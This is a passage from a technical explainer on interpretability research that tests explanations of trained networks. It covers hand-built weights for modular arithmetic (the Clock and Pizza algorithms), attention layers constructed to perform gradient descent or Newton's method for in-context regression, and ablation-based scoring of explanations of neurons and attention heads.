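For (m + n)² mod p, he changed the output weights instead, replacing q with the square root of q. This gave only about 50% accuracy, because most squares have two roots and the formula used only one. Modulo 5, for instance, the answer is 4 when m + n is either 2 or 3. The trained network's outputs responded to both roots. Giving each output the sum of the weights for its two roots would repair the formula. The failure shows that a rebuild can contain errors that inspecting the periodic input weights would not reveal, since those were the same as for ordinary addition.

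Gromov had no formula for multiplication. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), from the same research group, gives one using discrete logarithms. For any prime p, the powers of some number g include every non-zero number modulo p. Modulo 5, g can be 2, since its powers are 1, 2, 4 and 3. The product 3 × 4 is then 2³ × 2², and the exponents add to 5, which is 1 modulo 4. The result is 2¹ = 2, which matches 12 modulo 5. Multiplying non-zero numbers is therefore addition modulo p − 1 with the numbers in a different order, so the addition formula works once the weights are reordered. Zero has no logarithm, so it gets its own unit.

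Networks trained on multiplication modulo 97 had highly periodic weights after this reordering. Such structure is easy to miss without the reordering. Earlier researchers had reported that networks trained on multiplication used all frequencies, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes that result to using the wrong kind of Fourier transform. In a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113, the transform suited to multiplication showed a few clean frequencies.

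*Grokking Modular Polynomials* also extends the formula to sums of many numbers, although the width it needs grows exponentially with the number of terms. The paper joins multiplication networks to an addition network to build networks for arbitrary polynomials, including some that standard networks fail to learn. On n³ + nm² + m, for example, Gromov's trained networks never got more than 1% of held-out pairs right. These constructed networks don't reproduce a trained network. They show that a network can compute something with a simple formula that training doesn't find, so the existence of a formula is not by itself evidence that a trained network uses it.

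### Replacing parts of a transformer with fitted waves

Around the time of Gromov's paper, Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They trained the transformer, which has one attention layer with four heads followed by a layer of 512 ReLU units, on 30% of the possible pairs. They then replaced parts of it with trigonometric formulas and measured the loss. This is a kind of substitution, whereas Gromov wrote a separate network.

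In their explanation, the transformer first turns m and n into sines and cosines at a few frequencies. The attention and ReLU layers combine these into cos(2πk(m + n)/113) and the matching sine. The last step turns them into cos(2πk(m + n − q)/113) for each possible answer q and adds up these cosines across the frequencies. This is the wanted term from Gromov's formula, but the transformer mainly uses five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) of the 56 possible frequencies.

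The researchers tested several stages. The final scores for the possible answers, before conversion to probabilities, are called logits.

| Change to the network | Loss (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 |
| Activations of 433 of the 512 units replaced by fitted polynomials in sines and cosines of one frequency | 2.48 |
| Units' activations cut down to the waves in m + n at the five frequencies | 0.55 |
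| Activations of the ReLU layer cut down to ten directions, two for each frequency | 1.19 |
| All other frequencies removed from the logits | 0.72 |
| Logits replaced by a fitted sum of five cosines | 0.47 |

The first replacement raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. It covered the 433 units that a single frequency described well, and the other 79 kept their learned activations. All the other changes lowered the loss, but removing the ten directions raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing at random (about 4.73).

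Recovered performance wouldn't distinguish the changes in the table. With an ablated loss of 5.27, every change would score 100% to five decimal places, whether it made the loss slightly higher or five times lower. The raw losses are far more informative, but a lower loss doesn't mean a closer match to the original network. The sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits, and the network does better without the other 5%. The researchers' explanation covers how the network adds, and what it leaves out appears to be mostly noise left over from training.

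The researchers also took the replacements' frequencies from the original network's learned weights and fitted the coefficients to its activations and logits. How much this weakens the test depends on how many numbers they fitted. For the logits, they fitted five coefficients, one for each frequency, to more than 1.4 million values, so the quality of the fit comes almost entirely from the form of the explanation. Each unit's polynomial had up to 15 coefficients, which is still few for 12,769 input pairs.

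A more serious limit is that a polynomial fitted to a unit's activations describes the unit's output but not how the network computes it. Combining cos(2πkm/p) with cos(2πkn/p) requires multiplying them, and a ReLU unit cannot multiply. Nanda and colleagues found that the products were present in the attention and ReLU layers taken together, and the replacement supplied them directly. Two networks that form the products in different ways could therefore pass the same test.

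### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that trained networks do differ in this way. They used the name "Clock" for the algorithm that Nanda's team described. It places m and n on a circle, adds their angles, and reads the answer from the resulting angle. Adding angles requires multiplication, which attention can provide.

The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two points, which requires only addition. With p = 5 and frequency 1, the number 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 252°. The numbers 0 and 2 have the same sum modulo 5, which is 2, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 72°. Both midpoints are therefore on one line through the centre, and the midpoint for 1 and 1 is on it too. Each answer has its own line, so the network only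 has to find which line the midpoint is on, regardless of the side.

We can ignore the side by taking absolute values, which ReLU units can compute, as in the exclusive-or example. Zhong and colleagues use the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t. Doubling the angle turns both 72° and 252° into 144°, which is the position of 2 on the circle.

Both algorithms choose the same answer, but their logits differ:

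Clock: cos(2πk(m + n − q)/p)

Pizza: |cos(πk(m − n)/p)| × cos(2πk(m + n − q)/p)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.81 for 3 and 4 but 0.31 for 0 and 2, so the Pizza gives the right answer a lower score for 0 and 2. The Clock gives it a score of 1 for both pairs. If the two numbers are exactly opposite on the circle, as 1 and 7 are on a clock face, the midpoint is at the centre and carries no information. Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

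Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at a constant. Both learned the task perfectly, so comparing their outputs could not have distinguished them. The researchers kept one circle of the fixed-attention model at a time and compared its logits with the Clock and Pizza expressions. The Clock expression accounted for about 75% of the variation and the Pizza expression for 99%. The models also differed in how much the right answer's logit depended on m − n, and in whether small changes to the two inputs had the same effect. As the researchers increased the strength of attention in other networks, these measures shifted from the Pizza pattern to the Clock pattern.

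Someone who knew only the Clock could have fitted it to this network, found that it explained 75% of the variation and always chose the right answer, and attributed the rest to noise. Nanda's 95% is much better, but we can't tell from either figure alone whether the remainder is noise or a sign of another mechanism. There may also be more than two mechanisms, since by a strict measure only about a third of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had arranged the numbers in circles.

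### Shared structure across networks

Gromov's formula shows that the two patterns are closer than they look. Suppose that each unit uses the same phase for both inputs, so that α = β. Two of the unwanted terms had phases of α − β and β − α. These are now zero, so the terms no longer cancel, and each unit's average contribution becomes

cos²(πk(m − n)/p) × cos(2πk(m + n − q)/p)

This is the Pizza expression with its extra factor squared. With independent phases, the factor disappears and the logits follow the Clock. He et al. prove that networks of the first kind approximate a "flawed indicator function", which picks out the right answer imperfectly. In the squared formula, the flaw is a pair of extra peaks at 2m and 2n, each half as high as the peak at m + n.

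Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the division into Clock and Pizza is mistaken. They proved that if each first-layer unit adds one wave in m and one in n, and training treats the two inputs alike, the values entering those units can form only two shapes. They form the flat disc of midpoints that defines the Pizza when the two waves have equal phases, and a torus, the surface of a ring, when the phases are independent. The Clock requires a circle, which is impossible under these conditions. They then examined the trained model that Zhong's team had published as a Clock and found a disc, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation.

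That is strong evidence about the first layer of the model. The differences that Zhong's team measured in the logits and in the effects of small changes still stand, since they come from later stages or the whole network. Whether the two networks run the same algorithm depends partly on how much detail the word "algorithm" includes, but anyone rebuilding a network by hand has to specify every detail.

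McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, give a more general description of what the networks share, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and several frequencies together leave only one, as the two frequencies did in the example with p = 5. The researchers call the algorithm an approximate version of the theorem because a wave falls off gradually, so the groups have no sharp boundaries.

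The researchers tested this on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. In the first layer, they could replace the units with fitted waves without losing accuracy. The same simple waves worked in every layer of the networks without attention, but the later layers of transformers also needed waves in m + n. They proved that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of p is enough to separate the right answer clearly. Deeper networks and those with learned representations of the inputs use about that many, while networks like Gromov's, with one hidden layer and no learned representation, use every frequency. The researchers don't know why, and they have no useful bound on how many units each frequency needs.

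This description fits many networks because it doesn't specify the frequencies, the phases, the number of units or the way each layer forms its waves. Someone writing weights from it would still have to choose these. It is more useful for predicting what a new network will have in common with earlier ones. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the question of what networks have in common to those trained on other group operations.

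Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming waves in advance. He trained three two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53 and searched each for a small set of directions that was both sufficient and necessary for the task. He then fitted a linear map to what happens in those directions when one input goes up by 1. After grokking, this map was a set of rotations in all three networks, as the circle explanation predicts. The networks used different frequencies, and each used more than one, although one would have been enough.

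The frequencies also changed with further training. When Schiffman trained ten times longer with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, the set of directions grew from about 15 to 50, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. When he turned the penalty off after grokking, the set stayed small. He attributes the growth to the penalty being lower for many small waves than for a few large ones. A rebuild with the right five frequencies could therefore match a network closely at one point in training and miss most of its frequencies later, even though the network added correctly throughout.

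## Constructed attention weights and in-context regression

A network that adds modulo 97 needs only one rule, which training stores in its weights. Transformers can also work out a new rule from examples in their input, which is called in-context learning. For example, a language model given a few English words with their French translations will often translate the next word correctly without any change to its weights. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that attention layers do this by gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that also trains networks. They constructed attention weights that carry out one such step and compared them with trained weights.

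### Fitting a line inside the prompt

Their task was linear regression, which means finding the W in y = Wx from pairs of x and y. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this task is appealing because statisticians already know the natural ways to solve it, so a researcher can ask which of them a transformer runs.

For each prompt, the researchers drew a random W and ten random inputs, each a list of ten numbers between −1 and 1, and used W to compute their outputs. The transformer received the ten input-output pairs and a query, an eleventh input with 0 in place of its output. Training lowered the squared error of its answer to the query. W was different in every prompt, so the transformer could not store it and had to infer it from the pairs.

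They also simplified the attention by making it linear, which means it uses the raw similarity scores. A standard layer first passes these scores through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and add up to 1.

### One gradient step in one layer

Gradient descent starts with a guess for W, measures the error on each pair, and changes W by

ΔW = (η/N) × the sum over all pairs of (y − Wx) × x

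where N is the number of pairs and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. An attention layer also adds up one term per pair. It calculates a key and a value for each pair and a query vector for the token it is updating, and then adds to that token

P × the sum over all pairs of value × (key · query)

Von Oswald and colleagues chose the four matrices so that the two sums are equal. In the table, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. W₀ is the first guess for W, and semicolons separate the rows of blocks.

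| Matrix | Written weights | Effect on a token (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Key and query | [I, 0; 0, 0] | Keeps x and drops y |
| Value | [0, 0; W₀, −I] | Gives the error, W₀x − y |
| Projection P | (η/N) × I | Scales the sum by the learning rate |

The value has the opposite sign to the error in the gradient formula, so the last step is to multiply the result by −1.

For example, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) follow y = 2x, so the right answer for a query of 3 is 6. With W₀ = 0 and η = 0.2, P multiplies by 0.1. The values are −2 and −4, and the keys are 1 and 2. Multiplying the keys by the query gives scores of 3 and 6. The layer adds 0.1 × (−2 × 3 − 4 × 6) = −3 to the query's empty entry, and flipping the sign gives an answer of 3. One step of gradient descent gives the same answer, because ΔW is 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, and 1 × 3 = 3.

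The layer updates the two pairs as well, and a second layer with the same weights takes another step:

| Token | Start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
| Second pair | (2, 4) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Query | (3, 0) | (3, −3) | (3, −4.5) |

After each layer, the y entries of the pairs hold only the part of the original y values that the current W does not predict. No token contains W itself, which is 1 after one layer and 1.5 after two. The sums leave out the query token because it has no true output to learn from.

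### Comparison with a trained layer

The construction proves that a linear attention layer can run gradient descent, but not that training ever produces such a layer. Many similar constructions exist. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, showed that two layers of linear attention can carry out a step of Newton's method. Akyürek and colleagues also constructed gradient descent, using a chain of layers for each step. Von Oswald and colleagues noted that it was unclear whether training would find those weights, and they trained a layer to check whether it would find the weights in their own construction.

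Unlike the weights of the curve detectors, the attention weights were written from an algorithm and not from a study of the trained network, so their agreement with that network could not come from copying. Only one number, η, was tuned, by choosing the value with the lowest loss on 10,000 regression tasks.

The trained and constructed layers reached the same loss. On another 10,000 tasks, the researchers measured the difference between the two layers' predictions and compared their sensitivities, meaning how much the prediction changes when each entry of the query changes. In a linear attention layer, the sensitivities are the W that the layer has inferred from the prompt, so this comparison covers every possible query. The two layers aligned almost perfectly.

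They then gave both layers inputs larger or smaller than those in training, and the losses rose together. In the worked example, tripling the inputs turns the pairs into (3, 6) and (6, 12). The same learning rate now gives ΔW = 0.1 × (18 + 72) = 9, while an exact solver would still give the right value of 2. This shared failure is better evidence that the layers use the same algorithm than a shared success would be, because many algorithms succeed on the training inputs but few fail in the same way.

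### Averaging written and trained weights

Equal losses and similar predictions can still come from different mechanisms, so von Oswald and colleagues also averaged the written weights with the trained ones. The resulting layer had the same loss as the other two.

Two networks that work differently usually fail this test. If we average the weights of the two exclusive-or networks described earlier, the resulting network outputs 0 for (0, 1) and 0.75 for (1, 1) instead of the correct 1 and 0. Pairing the hidden units the other way also produces two wrong outputs.

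Before averaging, the researchers had to remove a difference in scale that doesn't affect the layer's output. The output depends only on the product of the key and query matrices and the product of the projection and value matrices, so doubling the first product and halving the second changes nothing. In the one-dimensional example, the constructed products are 1 and −0.1. A trained layer with −1 and 0.1 would compute the same function, but averaging the two layers' products would give 0 and 0, and the averaged layer would do nothing. The researchers therefore divided the trained key-query product by the mean of its diagonal entries and multiplied the other trained product by that mean.

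Interpolation is a less demanding test for a single linear layer than for the exclusive-or networks. This is because once the projection-value products agree, the prediction is linear in the key-query product, so the squared error of an average can't exceed the average of the two errors. But the researchers also displayed the trained matrices, which looked the same as the constructed ones after rescaling. Few rebuilds of trained networks match the weights themselves.

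With five separately trained layers, interpolation raised the loss except from some random initializations, even though the predictions still closely matched those of a gradient-based algorithm. Scale changes in one layer affect the next, and the simple correction doesn't undo them. A failed interpolation is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the researcher may just not have found the right correction.

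### Preconditioned steps

Trained stacks of layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Plain gradient descent is slow when the data vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the loss has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A learning rate above 0.02 makes the error in the steep direction diverge. At 0.01, the error in the shallow direction falls by 1% per step, so it takes about 460 steps to fall a hundredfold. The ratio of the two curvatures, here 100, is called the condition number.

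Von Oswald and colleagues found that the trained stacks behaved like a variant of gradient descent they named GD++. Each layer takes a gradient step and also replaces each input x with x − γXXᵀx, where X contains all the inputs in the prompt. With a suitable γ, this shrinks the data most in the directions where they vary most, which makes the problem easier for the next step. Only two blocks of the hand-written matrices change, so that the value includes x as well as the error and P multiplies the x part by −γ. For a two-layer network that used the same weights in both layers, fitting γ restored the agreement, and interpolation worked again. The five-layer network needed a separate η and γ for each layer, ten fitted numbers in total.

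Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, then proved that the hand-written weights are the best possible, up to scale, for one linear layer when the inputs are normally distributed and vary equally in all directions. The proof also gives the learning rate, n/(n + d + 1) for n pairs of d-dimensional inputs, so nothing is left to tune on such data. For ten pairs in ten dimensions, the rate is 10/21, or about 0.48. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves the claim in its title for the same kind of layer.

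If the inputs vary more in some directions, the best layer takes a preconditioned step, with a different learning rate for each direction:

1 / ((n + 1)λ/n + T/n)

Here λ is the variance in that direction and T is the total variance. With 20 pairs and two directions whose variances are 4 and 1, the rates are 0.22 and 0.77. The second term makes the rates smaller when there are few pairs.

The researchers also trained three-layer linear transformers on five-dimensional data of this uneven kind. The key-query matrices converged to the data's inverse covariance matrix, as preconditioning requires. They did not move closer to the identity matrix, which plain gradient descent would use.

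Under these results, the constructed attention layer keeps its form and still takes a gradient step, but one block of its weights has to change with the data. The proof of which weights are best covers only one layer. For deeper stacks, Ahn and colleagues proved only that such weights are among the points where training could settle.

### Newton's method

A stronger challenge came from transformers closer to those in use. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2-type model with softmax attention on regression in 20 dimensions. They argued that it runs something like Newton's method, a second-order method that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

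In one dimension, the best W is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x². The iterative form of Newton's method avoids the division by improving an estimate M of 1/S, where S is the sum of x²:

new M = 2M − M × S × M

In the earlier example, S is 5 and the sum of xy is 10, so M should reach 0.2 and W should reach 2. Starting from M = 0.1 gives:

| Newton iterations | M | W | Gradient steps needed for the same W |
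|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 1.875 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.1992 | 1.992 | 8 |

Each additional Newton iteration doubles the number of gradient steps needed to match the result. Fu's team looked for this pattern in the transformer. They trained a new output layer on the activations after each of the twelve layers, then found the number of Newton iterations and the number of gradient steps that best matched each layer's predictions. From the third layer to the ninth, the matching number of Newton iterations rose by about three per layer, while the matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially. Some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

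The average similarity scores are less informative. The transformer's errors had a cosine similarity of 0.991 with those of Newton's method and 0.957 with those of gradient descent. The two methods converge at different speeds but reach the same answer, so any transformer that solves the task will resemble both in its later layers.

In another test, the condition number was 100 and the steep directions changed from prompt to prompt, so no fixed preconditioner stored in the weights could help. The transformer performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps.

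This refutes the claim that each layer of the 12-layer transformer performs one plain gradient step. It doesn't affect the one-layer result, because a single layer provides no sequence of steps to compare. It also doesn't establish that the transformer uses Newton's method, because BFGS, another second-order method, showed the same linear trend. Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method.

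They also wrote transformer weights for Newton's method, using one layer per iteration and eight more to set up the computation and read out the result. A 12-layer transformer built this way would complete four iterations, but the trained one matched 21 iterations. The trained transformer therefore can't be running this construction. The construction shows only that the architecture can implement Newton's method.

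### Results since 2024

*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) narrowed the disagreement for linear attention by proving that GD++, with suitable settings, is a second-order method. The change it makes to the inputs gradually corrects for curvature, so the number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the condition number. Von Oswald co-wrote the paper, and Fu's team later cited the result in support of their own claim.

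That was again a proof about what a network could do, since training might not find those settings. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, examined the weights of linear transformers they had trained to fill in the missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case. Reducing the heads per layer from eight to one hardly affected the error, and the remaining matrices were almost diagonal and could be described by three numbers per layer. From these they derived a short update rule, which is GD++ when the missing block is a single number. The rule reproduced the transformer's activations after every layer, with a mean squared difference of at most about 0.0005 per entry. This comparison covered activations in a deep network, whereas the earlier ones had mostly covered predictions. However, unlike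 von Oswald's first construction, the rule came from the trained weights it was then compared with.

When Vladymyrov and colleagues added a different amount of noise to each prompt, GD++ behaved as if the noise were always the same. The trained linear transformers did better, using an algorithm that included a kind of momentum and shrank its predictions when the data were noisy. Vladymyrov and colleagues also prove that every layer of a linear transformer maintains a linear regression model, whatever its weights. Even an untrained network has such a model, so finding one is not evidence for any particular algorithm.

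Research on softmax attention is less settled. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) cites one analysis in which trained softmax heads approximate a corrected form of gradient descent, and another in which a trained softmax transformer performs ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalizes large values of W. The two analyses make different assumptions about the data, so both could be right.

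Matching losses can mislead even in very small networks. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives weights for a three-layer linear transformer whose output approximates two gradient steps. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports a trained transformer with an average squared error of 0.000058, comparable to the error after four gradient steps. In earlier constructions, a slightly larger transformer performs only two steps, so the trained one seems too simple to perform four. It may use a more direct solution that happens to be about as accurate.

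Perfect accuracy on the training distribution doesn't show which algorithm a model learned either. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) describes a linear transformer that applies one layer repeatedly. When it was trained with more repetitions, it learned an algorithm closer to a general gradient-descent solver and performed better off-distribution, although its loss on problems from the training distribution stayed at zero.

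### Language models trained on text

All these transformers were trained only on regression or similar numerical problems. Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that language models might learn in context through similar mechanisms, though they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of the process. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that the existence of weights that can simulate gradient descent is weak evidence about models trained on ordinary text. They tested the gradient descent hypothesis on LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights.

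A gradient step adds up the errors on all the example pairs, so their order makes no difference. But LLaMA's predictions changed noticeably when the researchers reordered eight examples, and they changed more than the predictions of models fine-tuned with methods that process examples in sequence. This counts against a plain gradient step over all the examples. It is weaker evidence against a deep stack of such steps, because each token in LLaMA can attend only to earlier tokens. In such a stack, the first example's error would be updated from that example alone, so order would matter even if every layer ran gradient descent.

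Shen and colleagues also compared the constructed weights with LLaMA's. At LLaMA's size, the constructed key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, while the real ones have far fewer. But counting zeros doesn't account for the many other weights that would give the same outputs. Rotating the key and query matrices together fills in the zeros without changing any output, and a model could also store x in a rotated form.

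In their third test, they gave LLaMA examples in the prompt, fine-tuned a copy on the same examples by gradient descent, and compared the ten most likely next words from each. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in a different order. On a news classification task, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%. The researchers fine-tuned either the whole model or the value matrix of one layer, whereas the construction updates a small regression model encoded in the activations. They could not search every part of LLaMA for such a model, and they concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

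Their results limit where the construction applies but don't refute it for the networks whose weights researchers have compared with it. To extend it to a language model, someone would first have to find the layers that hold the pairs and the errors. Von Oswald and colleagues took a small step in this direction by putting x and y in separate tokens, which is closer to how text presents an example and its answer. A trained two-layer transformer then used its first layer to copy each y next to its x, and its loss matched the loss after one gradient step instead of two.

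## Written parts placed inside the original network

Nobody has explained a whole language model well enough to write out its weights, or found the place in LLaMA where the regression construction would go. Researchers can still test an explanation of a single part by replacing that part with a version written from the explanation. This has worked fairly well for some attention heads, whose attention patterns short Python programs can imitate, but badly for a layer rewritten in English sentences.

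### The procedure

A substitution starts with a part that has clearly defined inputs and outputs, such as a unit, an attention head or a layer. The researcher writes a replacement that calculates the part's outputs according to the explanation. They also have to set the scale of those outputs, because an explanation such as "active on pictures of snow" doesn't specify whether the activation should be 0.3 or 30, and the next layer's weights were trained on the original values. The researcher then runs the whole network on ordinary text or images, with the replacement calculating a new output for each input. They measure the recovered performance by comparing the resulting loss with the losses of the intact network and of the network with the part ablated.

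A stand-alone rebuild only has to perform the task, but a part placed inside the original network must also supply everything that later layers use, including things the researcher never noticed. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe a unit in the image classifier ResNet-50 that responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs. A replacement written for "snow and skiing" would match the unit on its strongest images but omit the information about dogs that later layers receive. Weak activations together have a large effect. When Oikarinen and Weng set each unit to zero in turn, the 0.2% of images that most activated it accounted for only about 1.5% of its effect on the classifier's accuracy and loss. The top 10% accounted for 31%.

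### Ablation scoring of single units

An early use of substitution was to grade explanations written by a language model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, showed GPT-4 the passages that most activated a unit in GPT-2 and asked what they had in common. GPT-4 then used this explanation to predict how active the unit would be on new text. OpenAI released explanations of all 307,200 units.

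Bills and colleagues graded an explanation by the correlation between predicted and real activations. They also used ablation scoring, in which they put the predicted activations into the network and measured how much its output changed. Oikarinen and Weng report that most explanations scored very close to zero on randomly chosen text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* examined the same explanations and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

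Oikarinen and Weng adapted ablation scoring to image classifiers:

score = 1 − (loss change with predicted activations) / (loss change with the unit's mean activation)

Each loss change is the absolute difference from the intact network's loss, averaged over images. Before the substitution, the researchers multiplied every prediction by one constant and added another, choosing both constants to maximize the score on a separate set of images. Each explanation is a weighted sum of concepts, such as one that begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski. The best set of explanations had an average correlation of 0.377 with the real activations but an average ablation score of only 0.073. Earlier methods scored about 0.02 at most.

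Most of this gap follows from arithmetic. If the correlation is r, the best c and d still leave an error whose spread is √(1 − r²) times that of the real activations. Using the mean leaves an error equal to the full spread. If the loss changes in proportion to the error, then

score ≈ 1 − √(1 − r²)

For r = 0.377, the approximation gives 0.074, almost exactly what Oikarinen and Weng measured. For a second set of explanations, with a correlation of 0.292, it gives 0.044, and they measured 0.043. The approximation is too low for the weakest methods, but it shows how closely an explanation must match a unit to replace it. A score of 0.5 requires a correlation of about 0.87, and a score of 0.9 requires 0.995. Newer work on explaining units, such as *NeuronScope* (2026) for language models and *LINE* (2026) for image classifiers, still evaluates explanations by correlation, and a respectable correlation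 is little evidence that an explanation could replace the unit.

### Baselines, fitted scales and redundant parts

The mean activation is a fairly strict baseline. Using zero instead often inflates the score. In language models, one reason according to *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is that zeroing the activations passed between layers can disrupt how the model encodes word positions.

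Fitted constants can also mislead, although c and d are fairly harmless. If the predictions are useless, the best fit sets c to zero and d to the mean, which scores zero. The fitting method still affects the score. Oikarinen and Weng got noticeably higher scores by searching for the best constants than by calculating them from the correlation, as Bills's team had done. A scale with hundreds of fitted values would be riskier, because it could add information about the original part that the explanation lacks.

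The Hydra effect, in which other parts make up for a missing one, is harder to deal with. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied an attention head in GPT-2 Small that counteracts earlier parts of the model. After "All's fair in love and", some earlier parts predict "love" again as the next word. The head attends to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

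Suppose an earlier head adds 5 to the logit of a repeated word and the suppressing head subtracts 2, for a total of 3. If a researcher removes the earlier head, there is nothing left to suppress, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 5. Other heads, called backup heads, also compensate when a head is removed. When McDougall's team removed three heads that GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences with the right name, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the compensation. If a replacement barely changes the loss, only a comparison with an ablation shows whether the network needed the part at all.

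### Python programs for attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried substitution on a much larger scale, using ordinary code instead of English. Their programs calculate a head's attention pattern, the table of weights showing how much each word draws on each of the others.

A language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the programs. For each head, the researchers gave the model sentences from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and a summary of the head's strongest attention weights. They asked for a Python function that takes a new sentence and returns the whole attention table. The function could use standard grammar-analysis software, for example to find the subject of a verb. If the code ran, the researchers showed the model the program's best and worst cases, asked for one revision, and kept whichever version did better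 on held-out sentences. They generated fewer than 4,000 candidates for about $150 and ended up with one program for each of the 1,664 heads in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B.

To compare two tables, they went through them entry by entry:

overlap = (sum of the smaller weights) / (sum of the larger weights)

If a head gives three words weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program gives them 1, 0 and 0, the smaller of the two weights for each word add up to 0.7 and the larger add up to 1.3. The overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%, although the program put 70% of the attention in the right place. Because each row of both tables adds up to 1, an overlap of s means that 2s/(1 + s) of the attention is in the right place, so an overlap of 60% corresponds to 75%.

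The best programs reached an overlap of 99%, but a substantial fraction of heads stayed below 60%, which means at least a quarter of their attention was misplaced. BERT's heads were the hardest to imitate. BERT attends to later words as well as earlier ones, which allows more complicated patterns.

These results come from searching the whole library for the program that fits each head best. The best-fitting program had been written for a different head in 95.8% of cases in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama. According to the paper's appendix, the search raised the mean overlap from 46% to 61% in GPT-2 and from 28% to 67% in TinyLlama. The main text gives higher means for both, 69% for GPT-2 and 74% for TinyLlama, and reports 79% for Llama-3B. The library is thus closer to a catalogue of common patterns than to a set of explanations that each came from studying one head. Many entries are simple,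 and the most common pattern in GPT-2's early layers is attention to the first word.

### Replacing a quarter of the heads

The researchers then replaced heads in the running models with the programs, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, on TinyStories. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%, which is an increase of about 0.15 in the loss. Programs with higher overlap caused smaller increases, so overlap partly predicts how well a replacement will work.

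Programs with the wrong kind of pattern did far more damage. When the researchers replaced heads with programs from a different category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time they had replaced 5% to 10% of the heads. Setting the same heads to zero did less damage, so a bad replacement can be much worse than removing a head's output.

Hayes and colleagues also tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science, everyday situations and cause and effect. They found no significant loss of accuracy with 30% to 40% of the heads replaced, and concluded that the programs capture almost the full role of those heads. But deleting the same heads in the same order gave nearly the same scores as replacing them, until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were gone. GPT-2's results up to 40% would therefore be much the same if the programs did nothing.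 Each set had only 200 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points for an accuracy near 50%, so these tests could easily miss a small loss.

The programs look better when measured by perplexity. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, they did better than zeroing the heads at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. The researchers suspect that many of the heads replaced first are attention sinks, which put most of their weight on the first word and contribute little. "Attend to the first word" is also about the easiest program to write, so an order based on overlap puts many of these heads first.

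For heads that always attend to the first position, mean ablation would be a stricter comparison than zero ablation. If the vector at that position is similar in every text, such a head adds nearly the same vector each time, and a constant would replace it about as well as a program.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

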